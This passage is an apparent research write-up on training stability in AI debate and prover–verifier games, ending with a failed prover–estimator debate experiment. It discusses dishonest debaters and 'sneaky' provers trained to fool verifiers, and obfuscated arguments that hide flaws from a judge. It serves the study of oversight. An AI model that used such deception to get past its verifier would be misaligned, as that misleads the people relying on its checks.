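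The available measurements for language models concern a single loss, so they can't show rotation. *HessFormer* (2025) presents a tool for computing the spectrum of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, in very large models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, applied related methods to models with up to 100 billion parameters. They estimated each product of the Hessian and a vector from the difference between gradients at two nearby parameter settings, using a modest multiple of the compute needed for ordinary training steps.

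*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measured the curvature of the output layer in language models trained on preference data, without an opponent, and often found both positive and negative eigenvalues. Negative curvature in a trained debater would therefore not be enough to show that its opponent was stabilizing it, because training might not have reached a minimum.

*Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that the gradients of a 1.7-billion-parameter model became concentrated in fewer directions during reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning didn't have this effect, and it mostly disappeared when rewards were random. These are measurements of gradients, not curvature, but if debate training behaved similarly, a fit in a few dozen dimensions might capture much of its motion.

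### What carries over to debate

The same method could in principle be used on debate. A developer could slightly shift both debaters' parameters along a chosen vector, measure how their gradients change, and pass the results to the same kind of eigenvalue routine. If one network plays both sides, the method could be applied to that network's combined update. The computation needed for large models no longer looks prohibitive.

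GAN training can also produce good results without reaching a Nash equilibrium. Accurate debates would therefore be weak evidence that the debaters had reached an honest equilibrium, and debates could be accurate even if the debaters hadn't reached one. But the frozen-discriminator runs suggest that good performance may last only while the opponent keeps learning. A developer who stopped training the critic but kept training the debater might end up with arguments that beat that critic but are otherwise worthless.

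The measurement is harder for debaters that produce text. In an image GAN, the discriminator's gradient passes through the pixels to the generator, so software can compute the derivatives directly. Gradients can't pass through the discrete words that debaters sample, so training has to estimate them from the rewards of sampled debates. If the developer nudges the parameters by 0.01 and samples new debates at each setting, dividing by the nudge magnifies the sampling error more than a hundredfold. Reusing the same debates, reweighted by how likely each one is after the nudge, would reduce the error, but noise could still hide the small eigenvalues that determine whether the point is stable.

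The stability theorems for GANs don't apply to debate, because a GAN's discriminator is both opponent and judge. It learns throughout training and compares the generator's samples with real data. At the equilibrium that Nagarajan and Kolter studied, the discriminator scores everything zero because the samples no longer differ from the data. A debate usually has a fixed judge and no supply of correct arguments for the debaters to match. Further training can remove a weakness that the generator finds in the discriminator, but both debaters can exploit a weakness in a fixed judge throughout training.

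## Prover–verifier games and the order of play

In a prover–verifier game, the judge learns, as a GAN's discriminator does, but from questions whose answers the developer already knows. In the version Anil and colleagues introduced, a prover network sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message to a weaker verifier network, which then answers. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The game resembles a debate with one debater, who must always argue for "yes".

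Two properties from the theory of interactive proofs define a trustworthy protocol. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the correct answer is "yes". It is sound if no prover can convince it when the correct answer is "no". In statistical terms, the verifier must have perfect recall with some prover and perfect precision with every prover. The prover may be dishonest and argue for "yes" every time, as long as it succeeds only when "yes" is correct.

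### Eight orders of play

Whether the game's equilibria are trustworthy depends on when the prover and the verifier each choose a strategy (their network's weights), and on whether they learn the question before or after choosing. The relevant equilibrium is Nash if they choose at the same time and Stackelberg if one chooses first, with that player as leader. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders, assuming that at least one available verifier is complete and sound.

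| Order of events | Is every trustworthy protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium trustworthy? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, question | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | The prover reveals nothing |
| The four orders with the question before the verifier | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |

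In the last and simplest failure, the verifier chooses its strategy after receiving the question. It can then choose the constant strategy that outputs the right answer to that question, so it doesn't need the prover's message.

When the prover moves first, it does best by revealing nothing. Suppose half the answers are "yes" and the verifier replies optimally. If the prover's messages reveal the answer, the verifier becomes certain of "no" on half the questions, and the prover's loss is infinite. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 50 per cent on every question, and the prover's loss is one bit. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

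A well-calibrated verifier's average confidence in "yes" equals the share of questions whose answer is "yes", however much the prover reveals. A prover whose loss was linear in that confidence would therefore do equally well by revealing everything or nothing. The logarithmic loss penalises low confidence so heavily that the prover prefers to keep the confidence constant.

A verifier that moves first can commit to accepting only valid proofs. The prover's best reply is to supply a valid proof whenever one exists, which brings the verifier's loss to zero. Any verifier that is incomplete or unsound has a positive loss, so it can't be part of an equilibrium.

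When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, the trustworthy protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but there are others. In one, the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends no proofs. Neither can establish the protocol by changing its own strategy, because the prover gains nothing by sending proofs that will be ignored and the verifier gains nothing by reading messages that contain no proofs.

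### The binary erasure channel

Anil and colleagues studied training in a small example, the binary erasure channel. The prover sees a bit x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and wants the verifier to guess 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover may send "1" only when x = 1 and "0" only when x = 0, but it can always send a blank. So either number proves the value of x to the verifier, and a blank doesn't. The original example has several kinds of blank, which we can treat as one.

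Let a be the probability that the prover sends the proof when x = 1, and b the probability that it confesses when x = 0. The verifier guesses 1 with probability q₁ after a proof, q₀ after a confession and q₂ after a blank. A small regularisation weight λ keeps these probabilities away from 0 and 1. If the verifier learns much faster than the prover, it is always close to its best reply:

q₁ = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), q₀ = λ/(1 + 2λ),

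q₂ = (1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)) / ((2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ)).

When λ is tiny, q₂ is roughly the share of blanks that the prover sends when x = 1. Apart from a constant factor, the prover's loss is

L = −a log q₁ − b log q₀ − (2 − a − b) log q₂.

In gradient play the prover treats the three q's as fixed, so its slopes are

∂L/∂a = log(q₂/q₁) and ∂L/∂b = log(q₂/q₀).

If b < 1, the verifier is less likely to guess 1 after a blank than after a proof. If a < 1, it is more likely to guess 1 after a blank than after a confession. The first slope is then negative and the second positive, so the prover sends more proofs and fewer confessions. As a rises, fewer blanks come from x = 1, so the verifier guesses 1 less often after a blank, and the prover's incentive to send proofs grows. This continues until a = 1, when the verifier guesses 1 only after a proof, apart from the small error that λ introduces.

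Starting from a = b = 0.5 with λ = 0.05, the prover stops confessing at about time 0.23, when a is about 0.7. From about time 0.4, it sends a proof whenever x = 1. Once a = 1, the verifier treats confessions and blanks alike, so any value of b below 1 gives an equilibrium. Drift in b is harmless here because the verifier's best reply doesn't depend on b. In the checking game at c = 0, by contrast, drift eventually made lying profitable.

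**If the prover moves first**, it also counts the effect of its own choice on q₂. With N = 1 − a + λ(2 − a − b), u = (1 − b)/N and w = (1 − a)/N, the slopes become

∂L/∂a = u − log(1 + u) and ∂L/∂b = −log(1 − w) − w.

Both are positive, because log(1 + z) < z for any nonzero z > −1. Proofs and confessions therefore become rarer until the prover sends only blanks.

| At a = b = 0.5 and λ = 0.05 | Slope in a | Slope in b |
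|---|---|---|
| Prover treats the verifier as fixed | −0.65 | 2.40 |
| Prover anticipates the verifier's reply | 0.26 | 1.49 |

The two versions give the prover different incentives to send proofs. Sending more proofs helps the prover when x = 1, but it also lowers the verifier's confidence that x = 1 after a blank, which hurts the prover when x = 0. Only a prover that anticipates the verifier's reply takes this second effect into account. The prover's loss is 1.39 if it sends only blanks, compared with 3.14 under the trustworthy protocol without confessions.

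The verifier replies at once in both versions, so its speed alone doesn't determine which player leads. In the zero-sum games discussed earlier, a fast learner turned its slower opponent into a leader, because the shared objective has zero slope in the follower's strategy at its best reply, and the leader's ordinary gradient therefore already accounts for that reply. The prover and verifier here have different losses, and anticipating the reply reverses the slope in a.

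Anil and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent reaches the trustworthy protocol from any start in which the prover sends every permitted message with positive probability. Their proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. They also proved that the prover-first version reaches the uninformative outcome from the same starts. For the two orders in which the verifier moves first, they showed only local convergence.

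### Does training leave the equilibrium without communication?

In the erasure channel, a sufficiently fast verifier prevents training from settling where the verifier ignores the prover. Our own calculation illustrates how fast it may need to be. Suppose the prover almost always sends a blank, and the verifier guesses 1 after half of the blanks. If the verifier guesses 1 slightly more often after a proof, the prover learns to send more proofs. Since proofs always come with x = 1, the verifier learns to guess 1 after them even more often, and training moves away from this equilibrium.

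If the verifier initially trusts a proof less than a blank, the prover sends fewer proofs, and the verifier can learn their value only from those it still receives. Suppose the prover initially sends a proof 5 per cent of the time when x = 1, the verifier guesses 1 after 40 per cent of proofs, and q₂ is held at one half. The verifier then has to learn about four times as fast as the prover to trust proofs before the prover stops sending them. If the prover initially sends a proof only 1 per cent of the time, the verifier has to learn about 90 times as fast. If the verifier learns too slowly, training settles at an equilibrium where the prover sends no proofs and the verifier would distrust a valid one.

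This assumes that the players adjust their probabilities directly, as in the erasure-channel analysis. A neural network usually computes probabilities with a softmax, which slows changes to the probabilities of rare messages. The verifier then has more time to recover, but escaping the equilibrium also takes longer.

Anil and colleagues had a similar problem in their neural experiments. They found it helpful, though not essential, to update the verifier several times per prover update, especially to stop the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training. They also sometimes trained the prover to solve the task first so that its earliest messages would be useful, but this wasn't essential either.

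Work on games without proofs gives mixed evidence. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen's *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies a sender that learns by trial and error and a receiver that always gives its best reply. When the two had the same interests, training moved away from the "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. In simulations with 21 possible states, all 1,000 runs started from babbling and achieved at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication, though the sender never fully revealed the state.

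Calvano and colleagues found no stable outcome when the sender wanted a higher action than was best for the receiver. In their simulations, the messages kept changing meaning but remained informative, and both players did better than in the best equilibrium. A prover that always wants "yes" has a similar bias, but the erasure channel can still settle because the prover can't forge a proof.

In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) let both players learn at the same speed. The players had common interests and chose each action with probability proportional to the rewards it had earned so far. Their results rule out babbling as a long-run outcome when there are at least two states and two signals, but the players can still settle on an imperfect language. For instance, two states may share a signal while two other signals both indicate a third state. One such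 language achieves 80 per cent of the best possible success rate.

Babbling can persist if communicating reduces the sender's reward. In an example from *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the sender can signal only through its actions, which earn rewards of 4, 3 and 0. If the sender first learns to take the highest-reward action every time, the receiver learns to ignore its actions, and the sender then has no reason to give up reward to signal. A length penalty on a prover could have the same effect, since a prover that the verifier ignores would do best to write as little as possible.

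### Tests with a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the erasure channel with 16 messages, updating the verifier five times for each prover update. The verifier learned the intended protocol after about 400 iterations.

A verifier could reach high accuracy during training without checking the proof, by recognising some accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with true answers. To test for this, the verifier was frozen and attacked in two ways, by training the prover against it for another 500 steps and by optimising the messages directly. Under both attacks the verifier accepted every "yes" case and rejected every "no" case.

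For comparison, they trained a second verifier with a fully cooperative prover, whose reward depended on the verifier being right. Once frozen, this verifier accepted everything under either attack. The paper's tables list its precision as zero, which is impossible for a verifier with perfect recall. The captions call the measure specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects, which is zero for a verifier that accepts everything.

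A second task used 10 × 10 images, each containing a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier had to name the colour but could examine only parts of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the plus if it had the colour the prover was arguing for, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch it could find. The frozen verifier scored 1.0 against a retrained prover and 0.99 against optimised messages, while the cooperatively trained verifier again scored zero.

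These experiments show that training can reach a trustworthy protocol, but they provide little evidence about whether it stays there. Anil and colleagues stopped the erasure-channel runs once the verifier passed the frozen tests. On the image task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four random starts.

### Language models and separate training rounds

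Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to grade-school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family. One model played two provers under different prompts. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and the sneaky prover had to write convincing incorrect ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues proved that the verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound protocols, if the prover can represent any deterministic strategy. Their proof does not cover training, and they acknowledged that with neural networks they had no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently.

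Their procedure also differed from gradient play. In each round they trained a verifier from its initial weights on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained the prover from its own initial weights against that fixed verifier. Only the stored solutions carried over, much like an opponent pool that never drops early, dishonest debaters. This makes a cycle in which the verifier forgets old tricks less likely, but the procedure can't show whether two players who keep learning together would stay near an equilibrium.

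The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. After the first round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Against a verifier with a thousandth, two of them still succeeded until the fifth round. Human checkers with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

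The method was sensitive to the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause of either failure.

The results also depended on the reward. When the reward put giving the assigned kind of answer, right or wrong, ahead of being convincing, the verifiers didn't become steadily harder to fool, and a very small classifier could tell throughout training which prover had written a solution. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a verifier learns to recognise the author's style instead of learning to find errors. A debate judge that trains on the debaters' transcripts could learn the same shortcut.

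*Neural Interactive Proofs* points out that the equilibrium theorem of Anil and colleagues assumes a verifier that never accepts a false proof. If some errors are allowed, being a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a valid protocol. One reason is that a verifier minimising its average loss may accept many false proofs on rare questions to do better on a common one. The paper's own protocol lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds and scores both players on their worst cases. In this setup, the valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-first equilibria.

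This theorem is also about equilibria. For training, the paper proposes that the prover learn faster and that the verifier's update include a term anticipating the prover's reply. In the erasure-channel proof the verifier learns faster, but here the extra term gives the verifier a leader's gradient. The paper cites a result of Fiez and colleagues that such training converges locally, with high probability, to the neighbourhood of a verifier-first equilibrium. Computing the extra term exactly is impractical for a large prover, and the experiments didn't use these methods.

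GPT-4o provers and GPT-4o mini verifiers judged whether Python programs met their specifications, and were fine-tuned for eight rounds on their own successful attempts. The new protocol improved test accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone. In the debate version, the verifier accepted too few programs at the start, and fine-tuning made this worse because it used only the attempts in which the verifier had guessed correctly. Replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true answers greatly reduced the problem. An analysis of the game's equilibria would not have revealed this cause, because it lay in how the procedure selected its training data.

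Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, address a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues had found. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover reached about 60 per cent accuracy, against 80 per cent for a prover trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee first train a solver for accuracy and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, but must keep the final answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers.

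They proved that in the verifier-first equilibria of this game, the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the protocol is complete and sound. An honest translator must therefore present the solver's answer even when it is wrong, and the verifier should then reject it.

With Llama 2 as solver and translator, the system scored 56.9 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 57.0 for the solver alone and 22.3 for an ordinary prover–verifier game. Separating solving from translating may explain only part of the improvement over the ordinary game, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

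Kim and Lee describe the training as stable, but they proved nothing about its dynamics. They observed that the translator kept the solver's answer almost every time, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. In the ordinary game, by contrast, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training. In both games, the models restarted from their initial weights every round, so training could appear stable in this sense even if continuous training would move away from the equilibrium.

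## Prover–estimator debate and the experiment that failed to learn it

Kirchner and colleagues' equilibria are trustworthy when the verifier commits first. Prover–estimator debate needs the opposite order, in which the prover commits first and its opponent responds. It has a theorem about honest equilibria, and Guan and Hou have tried to train language models on it.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

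The protocol is a response to a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020), which they found while running debates between people, often on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error nobody could locate. One way to do this is to keep adding subclaims that would be true if the answer were right and would each have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. If the answer is wrong and there are enough subclaims, some are probably false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument.

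For example, suppose a liar claims that a large composite number is prime. The liar divides the possible factors into twelve ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number is composite, so both debaters know that at least one assertion is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number. If the critic has to pick a range, the liar splits that range into twelve again, and so on. After three splits there are 1,728 possible ranges. If only one contains a factor, a critic who guesses will find it in about one debate in 1,728.

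### The protocol

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras and colleagues free the critic from having to name the flaw. The critic becomes an estimator, whose only job is to give probabilities. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A coin weighted by that probability then comes up yes or no, and the prover earns a small reward if the coin agrees with its answer. Each round after that goes as follows:

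1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim holds, given the answers to the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The protocol draws random answers from them and applies the rule, which gives a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false) on the claim.
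4. If the prover said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the judge decides the claim directly, and this decision replaces the verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.

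The prover therefore gains by predicting which way the estimator will contradict itself or the judge. In the factoring example, the estimator can say that the number is certainly composite and that each range is equally likely to hold the factor. These estimates are consistent, and the prover can't gain by disputing any of them because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

### Argument stability

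An honest prover faces a different danger. The estimator might slightly lower its probabilities for many subclaims, making a true conclusion look doubtful without being badly wrong about any one subclaim. The size of this effect depends on the argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε.

For example, suppose a claim about a drug rests on twelve sound studies and fails only if at least three of them are wrong. The estimator can make the claim look most likely to fail by sorting the studies into four groups of three and giving each group a 5 per cent chance of being wrong together, with no two groups wrong at once. Each study then has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the claim has a 20 per cent chance of failing, so ρ = 4. If the claim needed all twelve studies, ρ would be 12.

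The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error that three of its authors found in the earlier definition. That definition limited the errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the estimate for each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. This excluded an estimator that gives some probability to a flaw shared by all the studies. If the first study is wrong, such an estimator is certain that the others are wrong too. This is a huge conditional error, even though its overall probability for each study is off by only a few points. The revised definition limits the errors in these overall, or marginal, probabilities.

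Before the correction, the definition required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank from subclaims to conclusion. Barnes objected, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language account, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, that this ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The revised definition allows such arguments, but they have a large ρ, and the reward for honesty falls steeply as ρ rises.

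Argument stability is a property of a single argument, not of training, and its definition involves no updates or gradients. A game's equilibrium could attract or repel training whether the argument is robust or fragile. Argument stability and training stability are connected only through the rewards, whose sizes depend on ρ.

### What the theorem guarantees

The reward at each stage is ρ times as large as at the stage before. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the weights are:

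| Stage | Weight | What the estimator's probability is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | 1/256 | The prover's answer, by a weighted coin |
| First split | 1/64 | A verdict from its own subclaim probabilities |
| Second split | 1/16 | The same, one level down |
| Third split | 1/4 | The same, one level down |
| Last claim | 1 | The judge's decision |

These weights exactly offset how much ρ allows errors to shrink. Suppose the estimator is wrong by 0.64 about the original question. If it admits this at the first split, it loses 0.64/64, or 0.01. If it instead stays consistent by spreading the error over the subclaims, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.16 or more, since ρ = 4. An honest prover who knows the answers pursues that subclaim, and the estimator loses at least 0.16/16, again 0.01. Passing the error further down doesn't help. The estimator gains 0.64/256 at the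 opening because the coin disagrees with the prover more often, but this is only a quarter of what it later loses. So its best reply to an honest prover is to tell the truth, and the prover earns 1/256.

With d splits, an honest prover can secure a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover who answers wrongly has no such guarantee, because for any fixed prover one can construct an estimator whose probabilities that prover cannot distinguish from the truth. Against this estimator, a prover who is wrong on a fraction γ of questions earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error that the estimator can reduce with more computation.

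The main theorem follows from comparing the two rewards. In an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover, the estimator's reward is within α of what its best reply would earn, and the prover's reward is within α of the most it could earn given how the estimator would reply. If α is below ε/ρ^(d+1), the prover's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 5ε. Of the 5ε, 2ε comes from the inexactness of the equilibrium, ε from the estimator's limited computation, and 2ε from questions on which the honest strategy may fail.

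The prover must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and the argument must be ρ-stable. Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, which is one in 25,600 when ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3. The limit is so strict because a single failure can reduce the prover's payoff by about 1 in the last round, as much as it gains from 256 honest debates. The judge must also decide the final claims correctly.

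The estimator has to be the follower because of how the proof constructs it. An honest prover wins against every estimator, so it can safely commit first. The proof builds the estimator that defeats a dishonest prover from that prover, by repeatedly playing it against itself, which is possible only once the prover's strategy is fixed. If the estimator committed first, the prover could search for subclaims that the estimator misjudges.

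This construction runs gradient descent on the estimator's probabilities, but it is not a training method. Each step needs the true answers to the subclaims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run it. It shows that a good enough estimator of bounded size exists. The bound is very large, since it contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims per split, which is about 69 billion when q = 12. A trained network might need far less, but the proof doesn't show this.

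The estimator must also be able to use the same abilities as the prover. In the comments on their post, Irving agreed that a much stronger prover may find arguments the estimator can't defend against.

The paper relies on "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games" for training. This is a large assumption, because the theorem's equilibria are global, whereas gradient-based training compares a strategy only with nearby ones. Even with a perfect estimator, training could settle at a point where no small change helps the prover but a different way of arguing would. The theorem doesn't cover the answers that result.

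### The size of the incentive

The calculations here use the paper's theorem but are illustrations that do not appear in the paper. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a correct answer earns the prover 1/256, or about 0.004, in a game where a single bet in the last round can win or lose up to 1. For ε = 0.01, the theorem requires α to be below 0.01/256, so training must come within about 0.00004 of equilibrium. If it does, the prover is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

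The incentive depends heavily on the argument. If the claim needs all twelve studies at every level, ρ is 12 and the reward falls to 1/20,736. The revised protocol is still a great improvement on the earlier one, whose reward at the same depth was (ε/8)⁴ when ρ was one half, or about 2 × 10⁻¹² for ε = 0.01.

Noise in the payoffs will make a reward of 1/256 hard to learn from, although it would be enough without noise. When the estimator rightly gives the last claim a probability of one half, a prover that bets on it wins or loses 0.5 at random. Suppose every debate has random variation of this size, and the prover chooses between an honest answer worth 1/256 and a false one worth nothing. If it picks each answer half the time, a batch needs about 65,000 debates before the true gradient is as large as the typical error in its estimate.

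Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a far lower figure, on the order of ρ^d debates before a useful signal appears, which here is 64. Their figure applies if most debates end with no reward and about one in 64 ends with a large one, because a developer then needs to run only about 64 to see a large reward. The higher figure applies when the signal is mixed with random wins and losses of similar size, because the number of debates required then grows with the square of the ratio of noise to incentive. Multiplying all the rewards by 256 wouldn't help, because the noise would grow too.

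The signal also weakens as the prover becomes honest. A prover that already gives the honest answer 99 per cent of the time rarely tries the alternative, and in the same model it needs about 1.7 million debates per batch. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found a similar pattern in control problems. They computed the noise-to-signal ratio exactly for simple systems, and it typically rose as the policy approached its optimum. In some cases it grew without limit, and noisy training failed to converge even though exact gradient descent did. Their policies add Gaussian noise to continuous actions, so the exact results don't apply to language models.

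Stability depends on whether the noise can overcome the pull towards equilibrium. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games* (2021) shows that, for gradient play with a fixed step size η, the mean squared distance from equilibrium eventually falls to at most 2ησ²/μ, where μ is the strength of the pull and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise at the equilibrium. The players keep fluctuating around the equilibrium instead of reaching it.

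If a weaker incentive reduces μ by a factor of 256 and leaves the noise unchanged, the bound on the squared distance becomes 256 times as large, so the cloud can be 16 times as wide. A developer could shrink it again by making the steps 256 times smaller, but reaching the equilibrium would then take about 65,000 times as many updates as with the original incentive. Averaging over more debates per update instead would take about as many debates in total. A real training run can therefore fail to stay near an equilibrium that attracts nearby strategies in the exact dynamics.

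The theorem compares payoffs, not their gradients, so it doesn't imply that training is pulled toward the equilibrium with any particular strength. The convergence result also assumes that the combined gradient always has a component pointing back to the equilibrium, which fails along a neural network's flat directions.

Language-model training usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when each output has the same probability under both models. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives the standard formula for the best policy under a penalty of weight β, which multiplies each output's probability under the starting policy by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

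A reward gap of 1/256 therefore multiplies the odds of an honest answer by e^(1/(256β)). With β = 0.04, a prover that starts honest half the time ends honest only 52 per cent of the time, however long it trains. To reach 95 per cent, β has to be below about 0.0013. Here larger rewards do help, since multiplying them by 256 has the same effect as dividing β by 256. A developer can also reset the reference model during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with a reset between rounds have the same optimum as one round at β/k.

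Even checking whether training has worked takes many debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell from the prover's average payoff. But the average payoff of a prover that is right 95 per cent of the time is only about 0.0002 lower than that of one that is always right. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per debate, it takes about 6.6 million debates to reduce the standard error to that difference. The payoff is informative only if the estimator is close to its best reply, because a dishonest prover can also get a high payoff against a weak estimator.

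### Several estimator updates per prover update

The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update. The estimator then plays close to its best reply in the debates used to update the prover, as the leader–follower theorem requires. In a zero-sum game, a fast enough follower also makes the right kind of equilibrium attracting, as in the quadratic games.

The advice is sound, but it gives no ratio to aim for, and it isn't clear how many updates are enough. The estimator, too, learns from small rewards. Against an honest prover, an error of 0.1 about the original question lowers its total reward by only about 0.001, though errors about the last claim lower it much more. The theorem requires a best reply to within 0.00004, and a few noisy updates are unlikely to get close to that.

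A developer who knows the true answers can train the estimator more directly by penalising the squared error of each probability (the Brier score). The penalty for an error of 0.1 is then 0.01, about nine times as large as in the game. This is a sensible shortcut for an experiment, although debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### Guan and Hou's experiment

Guan and Hou (2026) took this shortcut in *When Debate Fails*, which they describe as the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and further runs used models with 3 and 8 billion. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and judged each final claim by majority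 vote over several checks.

In every iteration, the two models held three debates on each question in a batch. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration, using the Brier score against the judge's labels. They updated the prover every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the starting model. The prover earned higher rewards for subclaims on which the estimator was wrong and for arguments that led to correct answers. The main run had up to 100 iterations, so the prover received about 20 updates.

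Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout, with at most a slight early improvement over a run without training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost constant. Larger models did little better, with prover rewards near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

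A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each one a probability near one half, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are fundamentally mismatched with gradient-based optimisation. They call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". Their abstract describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies or collapse into uninformative equilibria.

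Their own measurements don't support this. A prover with a flat KL divergence has hardly moved, so it can't have converged to a degenerate strategy or left an honest one. Guan and Hou themselves say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The run also can't show whether an honest equilibrium attracts or repels, because the prover didn't start near one and hardly moved. The curves would have looked the same if the equilibrium were strongly attracting, a saddle point or absent.

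Their limitations section also offers explanations unrelated to structure. The models were small, the debates shallow and the computing budget tight, and training did not directly reward the prover for coherent subclaims. They found the judge's feedback noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Any of these could have prevented learning even in a game with excellent incentives, and 20 updates is very few in any case. *SPEED-RL* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, notes that the gradient is exactly zero on questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. When the noise is much larger than the signal, a single update brings negligible improvement, and 20 such updates under a KL penalty would leave a prover about where it started.

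The experiment also used a different game from the one in the theorem. The estimator minimised its Brier score instead of the prover's reward, so the game was not zero-sum, and neither the theorem nor the stability results for zero-sum games apply directly. The theorem further assumes that the prover can answer its own subclaims and that the estimator is close to its best reply. Neither assumption held, since the prover wrote incoherent subclaims and the estimator was stuck at 0.6. The experiment does show that small models trained this way don't come close to meeting the theorem's conditions, which suggests that the incentives alone may not get training started.

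There may still be something like a structural mismatch. The reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of ρ with each extra level of debate, and a better model doesn't change that unless it also finds more robust arguments. This follows from the reward formula, but Guan and Hou didn't vary the depth or the argument stability to test whether learning got worse as the incentive shrank.

To test whether the honest equilibrium is attracting, a run would have to start near it. Guan and Hou propose most of the setup as future work: final claims that a program can check, a filtered set of coherent arguments, and an estimator trained to be well calibrated before the prover starts learning. A developer could then train the prover on the coherent arguments, briefly train it on false answers to move it away from the equilibrium, and resume the debate game. If the share of honest answers recovered after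 several different disturbances of this kind, the equilibrium would be attracting at that ratio of estimator to prover updates. If the prover moved further from the equilibrium, the developer could raise the ratio or enlarge the batches to find out whether a slow estimator or noise was responsible.

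## A safety case that needs training to reach the honest equilibrium

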